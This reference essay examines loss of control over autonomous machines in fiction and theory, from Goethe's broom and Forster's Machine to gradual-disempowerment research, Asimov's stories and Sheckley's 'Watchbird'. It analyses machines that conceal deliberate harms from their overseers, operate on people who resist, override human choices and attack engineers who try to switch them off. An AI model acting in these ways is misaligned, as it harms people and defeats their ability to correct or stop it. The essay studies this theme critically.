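# Loss of control over autonomous technology in transhumanist and speculative fiction

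## Control, tools and agents: the terms and a first example

Speculative fiction includes science fiction, fantasy and much of myth, and its stories are set in worlds that differ from the known one in some important respect. In one recurring plot, somebody builds, buys or summons a useful machine that works at first, but later nobody can direct or stop it. The hope for helpful machines is older than the fear of runaway ones. *The automaton chronicles* (Cave and Dihal, 2018) begins its history with Homer's *Iliad*, in which the god Hephaestus makes golden handmaidens who help him in his forge and cause no trouble.

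In stories about transhumanist futures, people change along with the machines, which complicates the plot. Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond their present limits of body, mind and lifespan. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil brought such ideas to a wide readership. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, has argued that the structure of their promises comes from Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing. In Geraci and Robinson's summary, the aim is to escape the failure of the biological mind.

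### Tools, agents and autonomous technology

A tool is a device that acts only when someone uses it, and only on the task they use it for. Hammers and pocket calculators are tools. An agent is a system that chooses its own steps towards a goal over time, such as a guard dog, or a program that is told to book a holiday and works out which sites to search. It need not be conscious. An agent is useful because its owner does not have to spell out each step, and in many stories this is where the trouble starts. Dihal argued in a Cambridge lecture that the qualities machines would need in order to fulfil people's hopes would also leave them free not to. That seems right for machines with something like a will, but a machine can also do a lot of damage without choosing anything.

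"Autonomous technology" can mean a machine that acts without direction, or technology as a whole following a course that nobody chose, whether or not any one machine acts unaided. Many people believe that technology follows such a course. *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) reports a survey of 1,078 people in the United Kingdom, in which 61.8% of respondents disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. Some gave a fatalistic reason: "Advances in technology will continuously happen regardless if it's negative or positive."

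Such answers show what Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio call sociotechnical blindness, the failure to notice that technologies always work together with people and institutions. *Journalists, Emotions, and the Introduction of Generative AI Chatbots* (2024) lists it among the supposed causes of anxiety about AI. If Johnson and Verdicchio are right, a course that nobody chose usually results from smaller choices made by many people.

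### What it takes to be in control

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This definition starts from what people want, whereas most writing about AI treats loss of control as losing control of the AI itself. It rules out goals that nobody can reach, such as travelling faster than light, and goals that only luck can deliver, such as winning the lottery. It also rules out events that happen whatever anyone does, such as the sunrise. A person, a company or a government can set the goal, and whatever they use to reach it, from a boiler to a workforce, is their system.

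On this account, control has four requirements. The most easily forgotten is the ability to set and reset goals. Someone who wants a job writes a CV, picks vacancies and applies. If an application fails, they try elsewhere, and after enough failures they may give up the search and retire early. A person who could only keep sending the same application to the same firm would have lost control of the search, even if the application was good.

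Next, the system needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting. A thermostat reads a room's temperature, compares it with the setting, switches the heating on or off, and takes another reading. If the sensor fails, the room will go cold even if the rest of the equipment works.

The room will also go cold in a bad enough blizzard, when the loop works but the boiler cannot produce heat as fast as the storm removes it. Chin and colleagues take this third requirement, enough capacity to meet disturbances, from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, who called it requisite variety. Only capacity that the system will use counts, so a powerful boiler that its owner has capped to save fuel also fails to keep the room warm in that storm.

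The fourth requirement is that sub-goals align with the goal they serve. A delivery company wants parcels to reach customers, and it relies on drivers who have aims of their own. Some of these aims, such as learning the guitar, don't affect deliveries. But suppose the company pays a bonus for delivering the day's whole load, and counts a parcel as delivered once the driver scans it at the address. If a driver scans the parcels, keeps them and collects the bonus, the company has lost control to the driver.

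Control in this sense comes in degrees and always belongs to someone. Chin and colleagues illustrate this with the *Titanic*, whose captain lost his ship and his life, while some passengers lost their luggage and arrived late but still got to America. They define *f*(*g*, *s*) as "yes" when *g* is a plausible goal and *s* is a system that can reliably achieve it. A person controls *g* if some system available to them gives "yes". So a person can control one goal and not another, even where one is part of the other.

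The definition can be criticised as very broad, since it covers both a stalled job hunt and the end of civilisation. Chin and colleagues accept this. They point out that people have been losing control in their sense for a long time, and that machines far short of superintelligence can cause it. As a result, readers cannot tell from the phrase "loss of control" how bad things are until someone adds whose control was lost and over what. The broad definition still seems useful for reading fiction, since plenty of fictional machines ruin lives without ever taking power.

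The social theorists Watson and Brezovec (2025), whom Chin and colleagues discuss, make a more radical complaint. They hold that nobody can command a complex system from outside, only perturb it, so control was always a fantasy. The reply is that their alternative, watching how a system behaves and shaping its conditions, looks a lot like what the delivery company does with pay and rules.

The four requirements also overlap, so which one is judged to have failed depends partly on the investigator's perspective. In the *Challenger* disaster of 1986, a rubber seal failed on a cold morning and the space shuttle broke apart. An investigator could call this a lack of capacity, because the seal could not cope with the cold, or equally a misalignment, because the aim of launching often had come to conflict with the aim of launching safely.

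### Four hopes, four fears

*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) surveys 300 fictional and non-fictional works and groups its findings into four hopes, each with a matching fear.

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity, becoming more machine than human |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
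| Gratification: machines that fulfil every desire | Alienation: people preferring machines to one another |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: that power turning on its owners |

Of these hopes, only immortality is transhumanist in itself, because only it requires going past a human limit. Ease, gratification and dominance require machines that serve people as they are, although a writer can make any of them transhumanist by putting the machine inside the body. Bodily enhancement itself appears among the fears. Cave and colleagues presented the inhumanity story to the British public as AI enhancing our bodies "so much that we become more machine than human", which a convinced transhumanist might not see as a problem.

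Cave and Dihal argue that control separates a hope from its corresponding fear, even though the machine may do exactly the same thing in both. If it does all the work, people who can still choose how to spend the day, and can take the work back, have ease, while people who can do neither are obsolete. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), which reports on four workshops with more than 150 experts, describes a similar pattern in audiences, whose liking for the technology depended largely on how much control they thought they had over it. One analysis presented there, of a dataset of more than 100,000 film subtitles, found that control, or the loss of it, was a recurring motif in films about AI.

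The pairs do not fully match public opinion. In the British survey, two of the supposed hopes worried more people than they excited. Gratification concerned 30% and excited 11%, while dominance concerned 34% and excited 17%. The scheme also describes English-language Western stories and may not apply elsewhere. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) contrasts the Western taste for figures like the Terminator with Japanese fiction, where intelligent machines are more often friends or tools, like the robot cat Doraemon.

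### Six stages of escalation

A hope rarely turns into its corresponding fear in one step. This reference uses its own scheme of six stages, given below, to describe how the change happens. The scheme is not based on a survey of works like Cave and Dihal's, and it is not a law of technology. Many stories skip some stages or reorder them.

1. Adoption: people take up the machine because it does something they want.
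2. Wider scope: it takes on more than it did at the start.
3. Less supervision: people check it less often, or the person able to check it goes away.
4. Dependence: people can no longer manage without it.
5. Divergence: what it does and what people want come apart.
6. Failed correction: people try to redirect it or stop it, and cannot.

### The broom that would not stop

Goethe wrote "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" in 1797 and published it in 1798, according to BookBrainz's *Der Zauberlehrling (Goethe ballad)*. It has fourteen stanzas and almost no plot, so it is a convenient first example.

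In Goethe's *Der Zauberlehrling*, an apprentice who has noted the old sorcerer's words and methods tries magic of his own while his master is out. He orders an old broom to stand on two legs, grow a head and carry water from the river for a bath. This is adoption without supervision. The apprentice appears to meet all four requirements, since the bath is an attainable goal, he can watch the tub fill, the broom is very fast, and carrying water serves the bath. But he has made sure only that he can start the broom. He doesn't realize that he has lacked the power to reset its goal from the beginning. His order also doesn't specify how much water is enough.

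The broom comes back a second time and fills the tub and every basin in the house, which is a small widening of scope. Once the apprentice has all the water he needs, the broom goes for more. This is divergence, and the requirement that fails is alignment. The broom is still doing exactly what it did before, but fetching water now threatens the house instead of serving the bath.

The apprentice tells the enchanted broom to stand still, then realises that he has forgotten the word that would change it back. He senses the flood and decides to end it, but he cannot act, so his loop fails at the last step. The same gap means that the broom's goal cannot be reset, a fault hidden in the original order. In his fright, he calls the broom spiteful and a creature from hell, but nothing it does supports this, since it is only carrying water. The broom is an autonomous machine in the sense that it acts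 without direction, but it is barely an agent, because it never chooses a new step.

The apprentice then splits the broom in two with a hatchet. He announces that he can breathe freely, but both halves get up and go to the river. He can now act, but he lacks the capacity to regain control, since he is alone with a hatchet and his only remedy adds another water-carrier. His decision was arguably already at fault. Chin and colleagues cite a theorem by Roger Conant and Ashby that a good regulator must have a good model of whatever it regulates. The apprentice treats the broom as ordinary wood, which would stay down after being split.

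At last he cries out for his master: "The spirits I summoned - I can't get rid of them." The sorcerer comes home, orders the brooms into the corner, and adds that only the old master can call them up as spirits. All four requirements now hold again. The sorcerer can reset the goal, his words take effect, they work on two brooms as well as on one, and the brooms serve his purposes. Dependence, the fourth stage, never occurs, because nobody in the house needs the broom and the apprentice could have carried the water himself.

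The disaster in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" can be blamed partly on an unqualified user, since the same broom is harmless under the sorcerer, whose expertise ends the flood. But the rescue also depended on him coming home in time to save the house, and on someone knowing the word that stops the broom. Many later writers keep the autonomous tool but leave out the master who can stop it.

Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) is about a maker who loses control of the being he has made. Later works on this theme include Samuel Butler's essay "Darwin among the Machines" (1863) and his novel *Erewhon* (1872), E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which is the source of the word "robot", and Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947). The term "artificial intelligence" dates from 1955, and the Royal Society finds that stories about it are most common after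 that year, including the films *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) and *The Terminator* (1984). The plot has since spread to games, such as Frank Lantz's *Universal Paperclips* (2017), and to scenario forecasts, which present predictions as a dated narrative, such as *AI 2027* (2025).

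## Dependence: losing control to machines that want nothing

Goethe's apprentice loses control of a broom in an afternoon because he has forgotten the word that stops it. People can also lose control of a machine gradually, over generations, with hardly anyone complaining, even if it works as designed and doesn't think or wish anyone harm. They come to need the machine so badly that they can't risk stopping or altering it, and then they have to make do with whatever it provides.

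### Machines that breed through their servants

Butler's *Erewhon* describes a country whose people destroyed most of their machines about five hundred years before the narrator arrives. The earliest part Butler wrote was "Darwin among the Machines", which he published in a New Zealand newspaper in June 1863 under the name Cellarius. In the novel, he expanded the idea into the "Book of the Machines". The narrator gives a rough translation of this treatise, which set off a revolution.

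The treatise starts with the objection that machines have no minds. It replies that consciousness arose on an earth that was once a hot ball without any. The danger it describes is the speed at which machines are changing, not any existing machine. But most of its argument would hold even if machines never became conscious. Red clover needs the bumblebee to reproduce, and steam engines need people in much the same way. Machines also cannot compete with one another for survival, but people do it for them, because anyone who neglects to improve his machines falls behind. An engine that saves coal will therefore have more successors than one that wastes it, even if neither is conscious.

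People seem to be in charge of machines, because a machine that stops serving them dies out. The author accepts this but concludes that machines gain control by serving: "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master." Machines spread by being useful, and the more useful they are, the more people depend on them to survive. He reckons that people would be extinct in six weeks if they lost every machine and all knowledge of mechanics, and that giving up steam alone would be like doubling the population overnight with no more food. So he asks his readers to destroy only the improvements of the last three hundred years, while they can still survive the loss.

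He also claims that machines serve in order to rule, but his evolutionary argument doesn't support this, since clover relies on the bee without intending to rule it. It is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant the rest, since his narrator thinks the Erewhonians far too ready to give up common sense for logic. They argue for years over whether a washerwoman's mangle is dangerous, then ban it along with the other inventions of the previous 271 years. A rival author argues that machines are only extra limbs, as a spade is a longer forearm, but he loses the debate. *Erewhon* is unusual in the six-stage scheme because the correction works, although the civil war over it is said to have killed half the population.

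### A Machine that nobody understands

*The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909) begins with people already completely dependent on a worldwide Machine. They live alone in identical underground rooms, where it supplies air, food, music and conversation at the press of a button. Vashti, who lectures on music, is content, but her son Kuno isn't.

Early in the story, Vashti finds her bed too large but cannot change it, because beds are the same size all over the world and a second size would require vast alterations to the Machine. Altering the people is easier, so officials examine every infant at birth and destroy those who promise to be strong, since an athlete would be unhappy in a room like hers. A committee also refuses Kuno's request to become a father. Mostly empty airships still fly because continuing the service is easier than ending it.

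Kuno climbs to the surface through an old ventilation shaft. The Mending Apparatus, a system of long white worm-like devices, repairs the hole he has made and drags him back down, along with the surrounding ferns and brushwood. He feels that something evil is at work, though the Apparatus is repairing a hole, as people built it to do. Later, the authorities abolish the respirators that let people visit the surface. A few lecturers object, then find they can compile a lecture about the sea from other lectures about it.

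Late in E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", nobody in the world understands the Machine as a whole. Those who did have died, and although they left full directions, each of their successors has mastered only a portion of them. The better a man knows his own duties, the less he understands his neighbour's, so supervision disappears even though nobody neglects his job.

The faults begin with gasping noises in Vashti's music. She complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus and threatens to go to the Central Committee, which takes complaints only through the mending committee. People get used to the gasps, and later to bath water that stinks. One night the beds fail to appear anywhere in the world, and the mending committee admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending. As the light fades, officials ask the people of Sumatra to familiarise themselves with the central power station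 in France. Then communication fails, followed by light and air, and the city's people die.

In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops," people lose control of the Machine while it still works, and its later breakdown makes that loss fatal. Before the breakdown, nobody can change the size of a bed, and complaints go round in a circle. Kuno tells his mother long before the first fault that "we cannot make it do our will now."

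People in Forster's world depend on the Machine partly for comfort, but also because somebody killed those who tried to leave. The bones of people who took part in a Great Rebellion lie around the exits, where the authorities left them as a lesson, and Kuno faces the same death for going out without a permit. But some exiles survive on the surface, so humanity as a whole still has an alternative when the city falls.

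### Drift, reverse adaptation and Ellul's stronger claim

In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner studied the idea that technology as a whole has escaped human direction. Two of his concepts fit these stories closely.

Technological drift happens when people adopt many technologies, each for a narrow purpose, and the technologies interact in ways that nobody foresaw or chose. Suppose the families in a small town buy cars to save time. The shops move to the ring road, where parking is easy, and the bus company loses its passengers and closes. Ten years later nobody can buy bread without driving, and the families never had a chance to accept or reject that outcome.

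In reverse adaptation, people adjust their ends to fit the means they have. Suppose a school wants its pupils to write well and buys a machine that marks multiple-choice tests. Essays take a teacher all weekend to mark, so the school sets more tests and fewer essays. After some years, its staff describe a good pupil as one who scores well on the tests. Winner was thinking mainly of large organisations, which may look for a mission to suit equipment they already own, or create demand for what they already make.

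Reverse adaptation is a difficult case for the definition of control because people can seem to have more control than they do. Vashti gets nearly everything she wants for most of her life, but she lacks the ability to reset her goals, meaning to want something else and get it. Satisfaction is therefore poor evidence of control, because people whose wants have shrunk to fit the machine will report being satisfied.

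Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist, had gone further in *The Technological Society* (published in French in 1954). His subject was technique, meaning any method that people rationally design for maximum efficiency, including administration and propaganda as well as machines. He argued that once people compare methods by efficiency, the most efficient one is adopted automatically, and the person who appears to choose it only records the result. On this view no owner, parliament or electorate steers technique, and anyone who tries will lose to competitors who simply use the most efficient method.

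Ellul's thesis is false as a universal law. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023, although they still worked, in large part for political reasons. A defender of Ellul could answer that nuclear power must have been inefficient once all its drawbacks are counted, including public opposition. But if "efficient" covers whatever people end up choosing, his thesis can't be used to predict anything. Winner's concepts depend only on the weaker claim that people often fail to look at the whole. He even proposed that people disconnect some systems for a while to find out how much they depend on them.

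### The argument and its weak points

Butler, Forster and Winner never put their shared argument in quite this form, but it can run as follows.

1. Each time people delegate a task to a machine, the decision is reasonable taken by itself.
2. Once the machine does the task, people's skills decay and so do the other ways of doing it.
3. Leaving therefore grows costlier with each delegation.
4. Nobody weighs the whole series of delegations before it is far advanced.

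People can lose control over machines gradually, without any single step causing the whole loss. Control comes in degrees, so a step that leaves people with most of it can still take some away.

The first premise is in tension with the third. If each delegation makes leaving harder, a careful person would take that into account, and some delegations would stop looking reasonable. The first premise holds up best when the burden falls on someone else. Suppose, using invented figures, that a hospital has ten wards, and each can save 10 hours of work a week by replacing paper records with a computer system. Each switch also leaves fewer staff who can manage on paper when the computers fail, which adds an average of 2 hours of work a week to every ward. A ward that switches therefore saves 8 hours overall, but adds 18 hours of work across the other nine. Once all ten have switched, each ward has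 saved 10 hours and taken on 20, so the hospital is worse off even though every ward decided sensibly. A manager responsible for all ten wards could have prevented this, which suggests that the trouble lies partly in how people divide up decisions.

One objection to the second premise is that people can relearn lost skills. The US Naval Academy dropped navigation by the stars in the 1990s and brought it back in 2015, when the navy had begun to worry about attacks on satellite positioning. Butler's Erewhonians burn every treatise on mechanics and wreck the engineers' workshops, yet some three centuries later their scholars work out from fragments what the old machines did. Skills are seldom lost for good, so the danger depends on whether people can relearn them before they need them. The navy had years to do this, and still had officers and textbooks. The people of Sumatra have a few weeks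 at most, in bad light, and the power station is on the other side of the world. Chin and colleagues count the loss of skill after prolonged use of AI as a loss of variety, which is the capacity to respond to disturbances. People don't notice this kind of loss until a disturbance arrives.

Institutions can also reverse course, which counts against the third premise. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, uses the history of technology to dispute the idea that societies are carried along helplessly. British railway companies fought over the width of their tracks until Parliament settled it with the Gauge Act of 1846. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811–12, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. The Writers Guild of America went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI.

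These cases show that people resist and that a legislature can choose, but they are weaker evidence that people can escape dependence once it has formed. The railway case illustrates lock-in, since a standard gets harder to leave as more track is built to it. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. In *Erewhon* the reversal succeeds, but it requires sacrifices that few people would choose to make. It seems that leaving usually gets harder but seldom becomes impossible, and that a society can lose a good deal of control well before leaving becomes impossible.

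The fourth premise has a political problem. Perhaps nobody in the hospital's wards "weighed the whole", but managers at the company that sold them the system may know exactly how hard it will be to stop using it, and may have planned it that way. If so, saying that "technology" took over hides a choice that particular people made for profit. Jedlička borrows an image from Alex Roland's *War and Technology* (2016), in which an invention opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. He adds that those who want to go through may hire others to open the door.

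Forster's narrator rejects this sort of explanation. He says the Central Committee merely announced each development and yielded to an "invincible pressure" of unknown origin. But the Committee also decides who may have children and who dies on the surface, so it seems to have choices. Control is always someone's, so if the owners still have it, that changes the conclusion without refuting it, because everyone else has lost control. The loss is complete only if the owners are as unable to change course as their customers.

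### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could cause a complete loss of control. Kulveit and colleagues think economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well so far for two reasons. People deliberately steer these systems by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people, which Kulveit and colleagues consider more important and easier to overlook. For example, a government that relies on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing.

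If AI systems do the work instead, people would lose influence both as workers and as consumers. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and around 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour for over a century. People influence what the economy makes by spending money, which most of them earn by working. If their work were no longer needed, then without redistribution on an unprecedented scale, demand would come from whoever or whatever earned the money instead. Kulveit and colleagues compare the political effect to that of rentier states, which live on oil or similar revenue and can give less attention to their citizens.

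Their version also strengthens the second premise of the argument above. Skills can decay before any machine replaces them, because students and firms stop investing in abilities they expect AI to take over. That leaves fewer capable people, which makes the eventual switch to AI more attractive.

They use an example about redistribution to argue that one system may fail to correct another. If a state taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, poverty would end, but citizens would depend for everything on a state that no longer needed them for revenue. Actors can also use influence in one system to gain it in others, as tobacco companies did when they used their money to shape both policy and public attitudes.

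They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than ever while their share of influence shrinks towards nothing, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to afford land, energy and food when there is little economic reason to supply them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as unintentional, non-linear and caused by many agents. Its flowchart covers only absolute disempowerment, in which displaced workers cannot meet their basic needs.

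Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe this more briefly in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) as an erosion of control. People hand over one decision after another to systems that become indispensable and hard to unwind, without a revolt that would prompt them to react. The paper is mostly about deterrence between states, and critics have focused on that. Kulveit and colleagues also explain why institutions that looked after people for centuries might stop, which this account does not.

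Jedlička criticises the argument for gradual disempowerment as technological determinism with some social science added. He says all its feedback loops make matters worse and the people in it behave like onlookers. He expects political blocs to form for and against AI, and Europe, China and the United States to take different approaches, which would make a "global and permanent" outcome less likely.

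The point about feedback is good, because a model that contains only reinforcing loops will always end in disaster. The charge that people merely look on is less fair. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts and revolutions, and argue that each loses its force once employers don't need the strikers and governments don't need human soldiers. Past revolts happened in economies that needed the rebels' labour, so they don't show whether such leverage would survive. Timing matters more than these precedents. Jedlička's conflicts could change the outcome if people organise while employers and states still need them, but the argument for gradual disempowerment is strongest if they wait.

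### When the managers are kind

Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) is set in a world close to relative disempowerment. In 2052 four great computers, the Machines, run the economies of Earth's four regions, and there is no war or poverty. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, worries about small errors, such as a steel company producing too much and a canal in Mexico falling behind schedule. When he asks a Machine why, it replies that the matter admits of no explanation.

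Byerley consults the officials in charge of the four regions and notices that the errors have hurt people connected with the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines. He concludes that members of the Society are disobeying the Machines' instructions to discredit them, and he proposes suppressing the Society. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells him this would be useless and unnecessary. When a manager ignores an instruction, the Machine allows for his disobedience in its next calculation. She thinks the errors are deliberate. The Machines were built not to harm people and have come to apply that rule to humanity as a whole. Since humanity would suffer without them, they have slightly harmed a few opponents, and they keep quiet about it because the truth would upset people.

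The Machines want nothing for themselves, and on Calvin's account they are right about what is good for people. Whether this counts as loss of control depends on people's goal. If they want food and peace, the Machines provide both more reliably than any earlier system. But people can also set the goal of running their own economy, or merely of going back to making their own mistakes, and they will never reach it. The Society tries, and the Machines compensate for its interference. Byerley cannot even check Calvin's explanation, because only the Machines could confirm it, so he has also lost the ability to tell what is happening.

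The food and peace may not count as controlled either. If the Machines will provide prosperity regardless of what anyone asks for, that prosperity resembles the sunrise, which Chin and colleagues' definition excludes. A thermostat also keeps a room warm without further instructions, but its owner controls the temperature because the owner can turn the thermostat down. Nobody in Asimov's story can turn the Machines down, so under this definition his people have lost control, even though they live well.

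Calvin answers that humanity never had any say in its future, because it was always at the mercy of economic and natural forces it didn't understand. That fairly describes much of history, but Calvin treats control as something people either have entirely or lack. Before the Machines, a government could adopt a foolish policy, see the results and change it. In 2052 Byerley can still order such a policy, but the Machines will correct for it. He might reasonably accept this in exchange for an end to war, but he would also be accepting it for everyone born afterwards, who could not reverse his decision.

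## Literal obedience: machines that do what they were told

The Machines in "The Evitable Conflict" give people the food and peace that most of them want. In other stories, machines follow an order just as faithfully but produce a result nobody wants. The order is often well meant, such as an order to keep people safe, but it causes trouble because it leaves something out.

A misspecified goal leaves out something that the people who set it care about. Suppose a family tells a robot mower to cut everything in the garden short, and it cuts down the tulips, which the family cared about but never mentioned. This differs from malfunction, misuse and rebellion. If the mower has a map of the flower beds and a faulty sensor steers it into them, it has malfunctioned, and a repair will help. If a neighbour with a grudge sends it into the beds, that is misuse, and a lock will help. If the mower had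 aims of its own and cut the tulips in defiance of the family, that would be rebellion. Neither a repair nor a lock helps with a misspecified goal, because the mower works and its owners gave the order. The family has to change the order, and they may not notice what is missing from it until the tulips have been cut.

### Robots that guard people from harm

Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (Astounding Science Fiction, July 1947) is about robots called humanoids, whose motto is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm." Underhill, who sells an older kind of household robot in the small town of Two Rivers, finds that the humanoids have opened a shop there with no human staff. They greet him by name, offer free trials, and tell him they have ended human unhappiness on many other planets. Their brochure shows a woman toiling at a stove, a typewriter and a factory machine, and then enjoying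 herself while a humanoid does the work.

The humanoids soon replace the town's police officers and bank tellers and put Underhill out of business. They also watch everything people do and prevent anything that might hurt them. When people resist, the humanoids operate on their brains, and the patients are content afterwards.

Underhill's lodger, Sledge, turns out to be the humanoids' inventor. A discovery of his had led to a war that destroyed his planet, so he built robots that would help people and that nobody could turn to bad ends. That safeguard also prevents him from changing them. He and Underhill try to destroy the humanoids' base with a beam and fail. The humanoids operate on Sledge, who then declares himself happy, and they drive Underhill home. Underhill, who early in the story mends a screen door and enjoys working with his hands, ends it sitting with them folded because there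 is nothing left for him to do.

The humanoids do not malfunction, and Sledge has made them almost impossible to misuse. But the same protection prevents correction, since a robot that ignores tyrants' attempts to change its orders will ignore its inventor's too. The motto is also a problem because it requires the humanoids both to obey people and to guard them, without specifying which duty takes priority when someone asks for a sharp saw.

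### How much safety is freedom worth?

The motto leaves out the freedom people can lose when they are made safer, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a town can choose between three policies. With warnings, it has 50 accidents a year and people keep 95 out of 100 points of freedom. With supervision, it has 10 accidents and people keep 60 points. With everyone confined to padded rooms, it has 0.1 accidents and people keep 5 points.

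Let each policy's score be its freedom multiplied by *w*, minus its accidents per year. The weight *w* is the number of extra accidents per year that people would accept for one more point of freedom.

| Policy | Accidents | Freedom | Score if *w* = 0 | Score if *w* = 0.5 | Score if *w* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 50 | 95 | −50 | −2.5 | 140 |
| Supervision | 10 | 60 | −10 | 20 | 110 |
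| Confinement | 0.1 | 5 | −0.1 | 2.4 | 9.9 |

Confinement is better than supervision when −0.1 + 5*w* > −10 + 60*w*, so when *w* is below 0.18. Supervision is better than warnings when −10 + 60*w* > −50 + 95*w*, so when *w* is below about 1.14. Confinement is therefore best below 0.18, supervision between 0.18 and about 1.14, and warnings above that.

Someone who orders a machine to "prevent accidents" doesn't state *w*, the weight to give freedom. Another person would fill in a sensible value without thinking. A machine that counts only accidents has in effect set *w* to zero, and it will choose to confine people even though nobody involved has anything against freedom.

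The same omission can be harmless for years if the machine is weak. A machine that can't confine anyone will choose supervision, which also suits every townsperson whose *w* lies between 0.18 and 1.14. They might conclude that it shares their values. The unchanged order becomes dangerous when the machine gains the power to build padded rooms.

Writing *w* into the order would help, but the town would first have to agree on its value, and a mountaineer and the parent of a toddler will want different values. The town would also have to list everything else that matters. If it added happiness to the score, Williamson's humanoids could raise the score by operating on people, since their surgical patients are happy.

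### Two rules in balance

Asimov's story "Runaround" (1942) was the first to set out his Three Laws of Robotics, which rank a robot's duties. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey people's orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third Law requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the others.

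In the story, two men on Mercury, Powell and Donovan, need selenium to repair the equipment that shields them from the sun. They send a robot, Speedy, to fetch some from a pool. When he doesn't return, they find him running in circles around the pool and talking nonsense.

Speedy is working as his makers designed him. The Laws are written as a strict ranking, but in the robot they act more like forces of varying strength. Donovan gave the order casually, so the Second Law pulls Speedy towards the pool only weakly. The Third Law pushes him away from the danger near the pool, and his makers strengthened that Law because he was expensive. He circles where the two forces are equal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the order pulls with a strength of 10 at any distance, while the danger pushes with a strength of 100 divided by the distance in metres. The forces balance at 10 metres. An order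 five times as strong would bring him to within 2 metres, but as long as the danger pushes harder the closer he gets, he will always stop at some distance.

Powell and Donovan first try to drive Speedy back by increasing the danger with chemicals, but he only settles into a new balance. Powell then walks out into the deadly sunlight. The First Law overrides the other two, so Speedy rescues him. The men send him out again with a much firmer order, and he brings back the selenium.

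Speedy's rules have weights, unlike the humanoids' motto, but his makers chose them without an errand like this one in mind. Powell can fix the problem because he knows how to trigger the higher-ranking First Law. But that law causes problems too if "harm" includes a broken leg. A robot that may not allow harm through inaction could then let no one go skiing, and it would have to ignore an order to stand aside because the First Law outranks the Second. Read this way, the First Law would make robots behave like the humanoids. Asimov's robots mostly behave better because they understand harm more narrowly, but the wording of the Laws does not guarantee that reading.

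### A definition that keeps growing

In Sheckley's *Watchbird* (1953), the American government has seven companies build flying machines to prevent murder. The machines sense a killer's intention and knock him down with an electric shock. Gelsen, one of the manufacturers, has doubts about the circuits that let the machines learn, but without those circuits they would stop only an estimated 70% of murders.

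His engineer, Macintyre, reassures him by listing the five conditions in the design. The watchbirds' purpose is to stop living organisms from committing murder. Murder is an act of violence in which one living organism breaks, mangles, maltreats or otherwise stops the functions of another. Most murderers give off certain chemical and electrical signs, and the watchbirds can find those who don't by looking for anything else that fits the definition. Macintyre calls this foolproof. He adds, correctly, that the machines are no more conscious than a thermometer, but this does not make them safe.

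At first violent crime falls by half, then by half again. Then a watchbird knocks out a man at a slaughterhouse. Others stop an execution, a farmer whipping his horse, and a fisherman whose family is starving. A watchbird shocks an old man for stalking a fly, and he dies. A patient dies because a watchbird will not let the surgeon operate. Because the machines share whatever they learn, each mistake spreads across the country. They come to regard themselves as living organisms, and they attack the engineers who try to switch them off. They then start protecting cars, radios, crops and finally the Earth itself, which farmers may no longer plough.

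The watchbirds go wrong in two different ways. Their designers' definition of murder covered slaughtering a cow from the first day, so in that case the goal is misspecified. But a parked car isn't a living organism on any ordinary reading. The watchbirds conclude that it is by generalising badly from themselves, since they are metal, they run, and they have decided that they are alive. A better definition of murder would have protected the slaughterman, but might not have protected a driver reaching for his ignition key.

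The designers included one exception, which allows a watchbird to kill a murderer if all other means fail. As the definition of murder expands, the watchbirds count more murders. They conclude that mild shocks don't work and start shocking to kill. Meanwhile, ordinary homicide rises by 50% because the watchbirds are guarding cars and attacking spiders.

Macintyre decides they should have qualified the conditions. Gelsen replies that they would need to know exactly what murder is and why it is wrong, and that people who knew that wouldn't need watchbirds. Gelsen overstates the problem, since a short list of exceptions for butchers, surgeons and fishermen would have prevented many of the early deaths. His reply applies better to cases nobody would have thought to list.

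The government responds by building the Hawk, an armoured machine that hunts watchbirds. It learns faster than they do, and to save time its builders leave out any circuits that would restrict it. Gelsen had wanted to let the watchbirds wear out, but that could take a year, and people were already starving. The government's hurry is understandable, but it makes the mistake of dealing with one unrestricted learning machine by releasing another. In the last lines of the story, a Hawk discovers that there are other kinds of living organism to kill.

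### Wiener's warning and the paperclip maximiser

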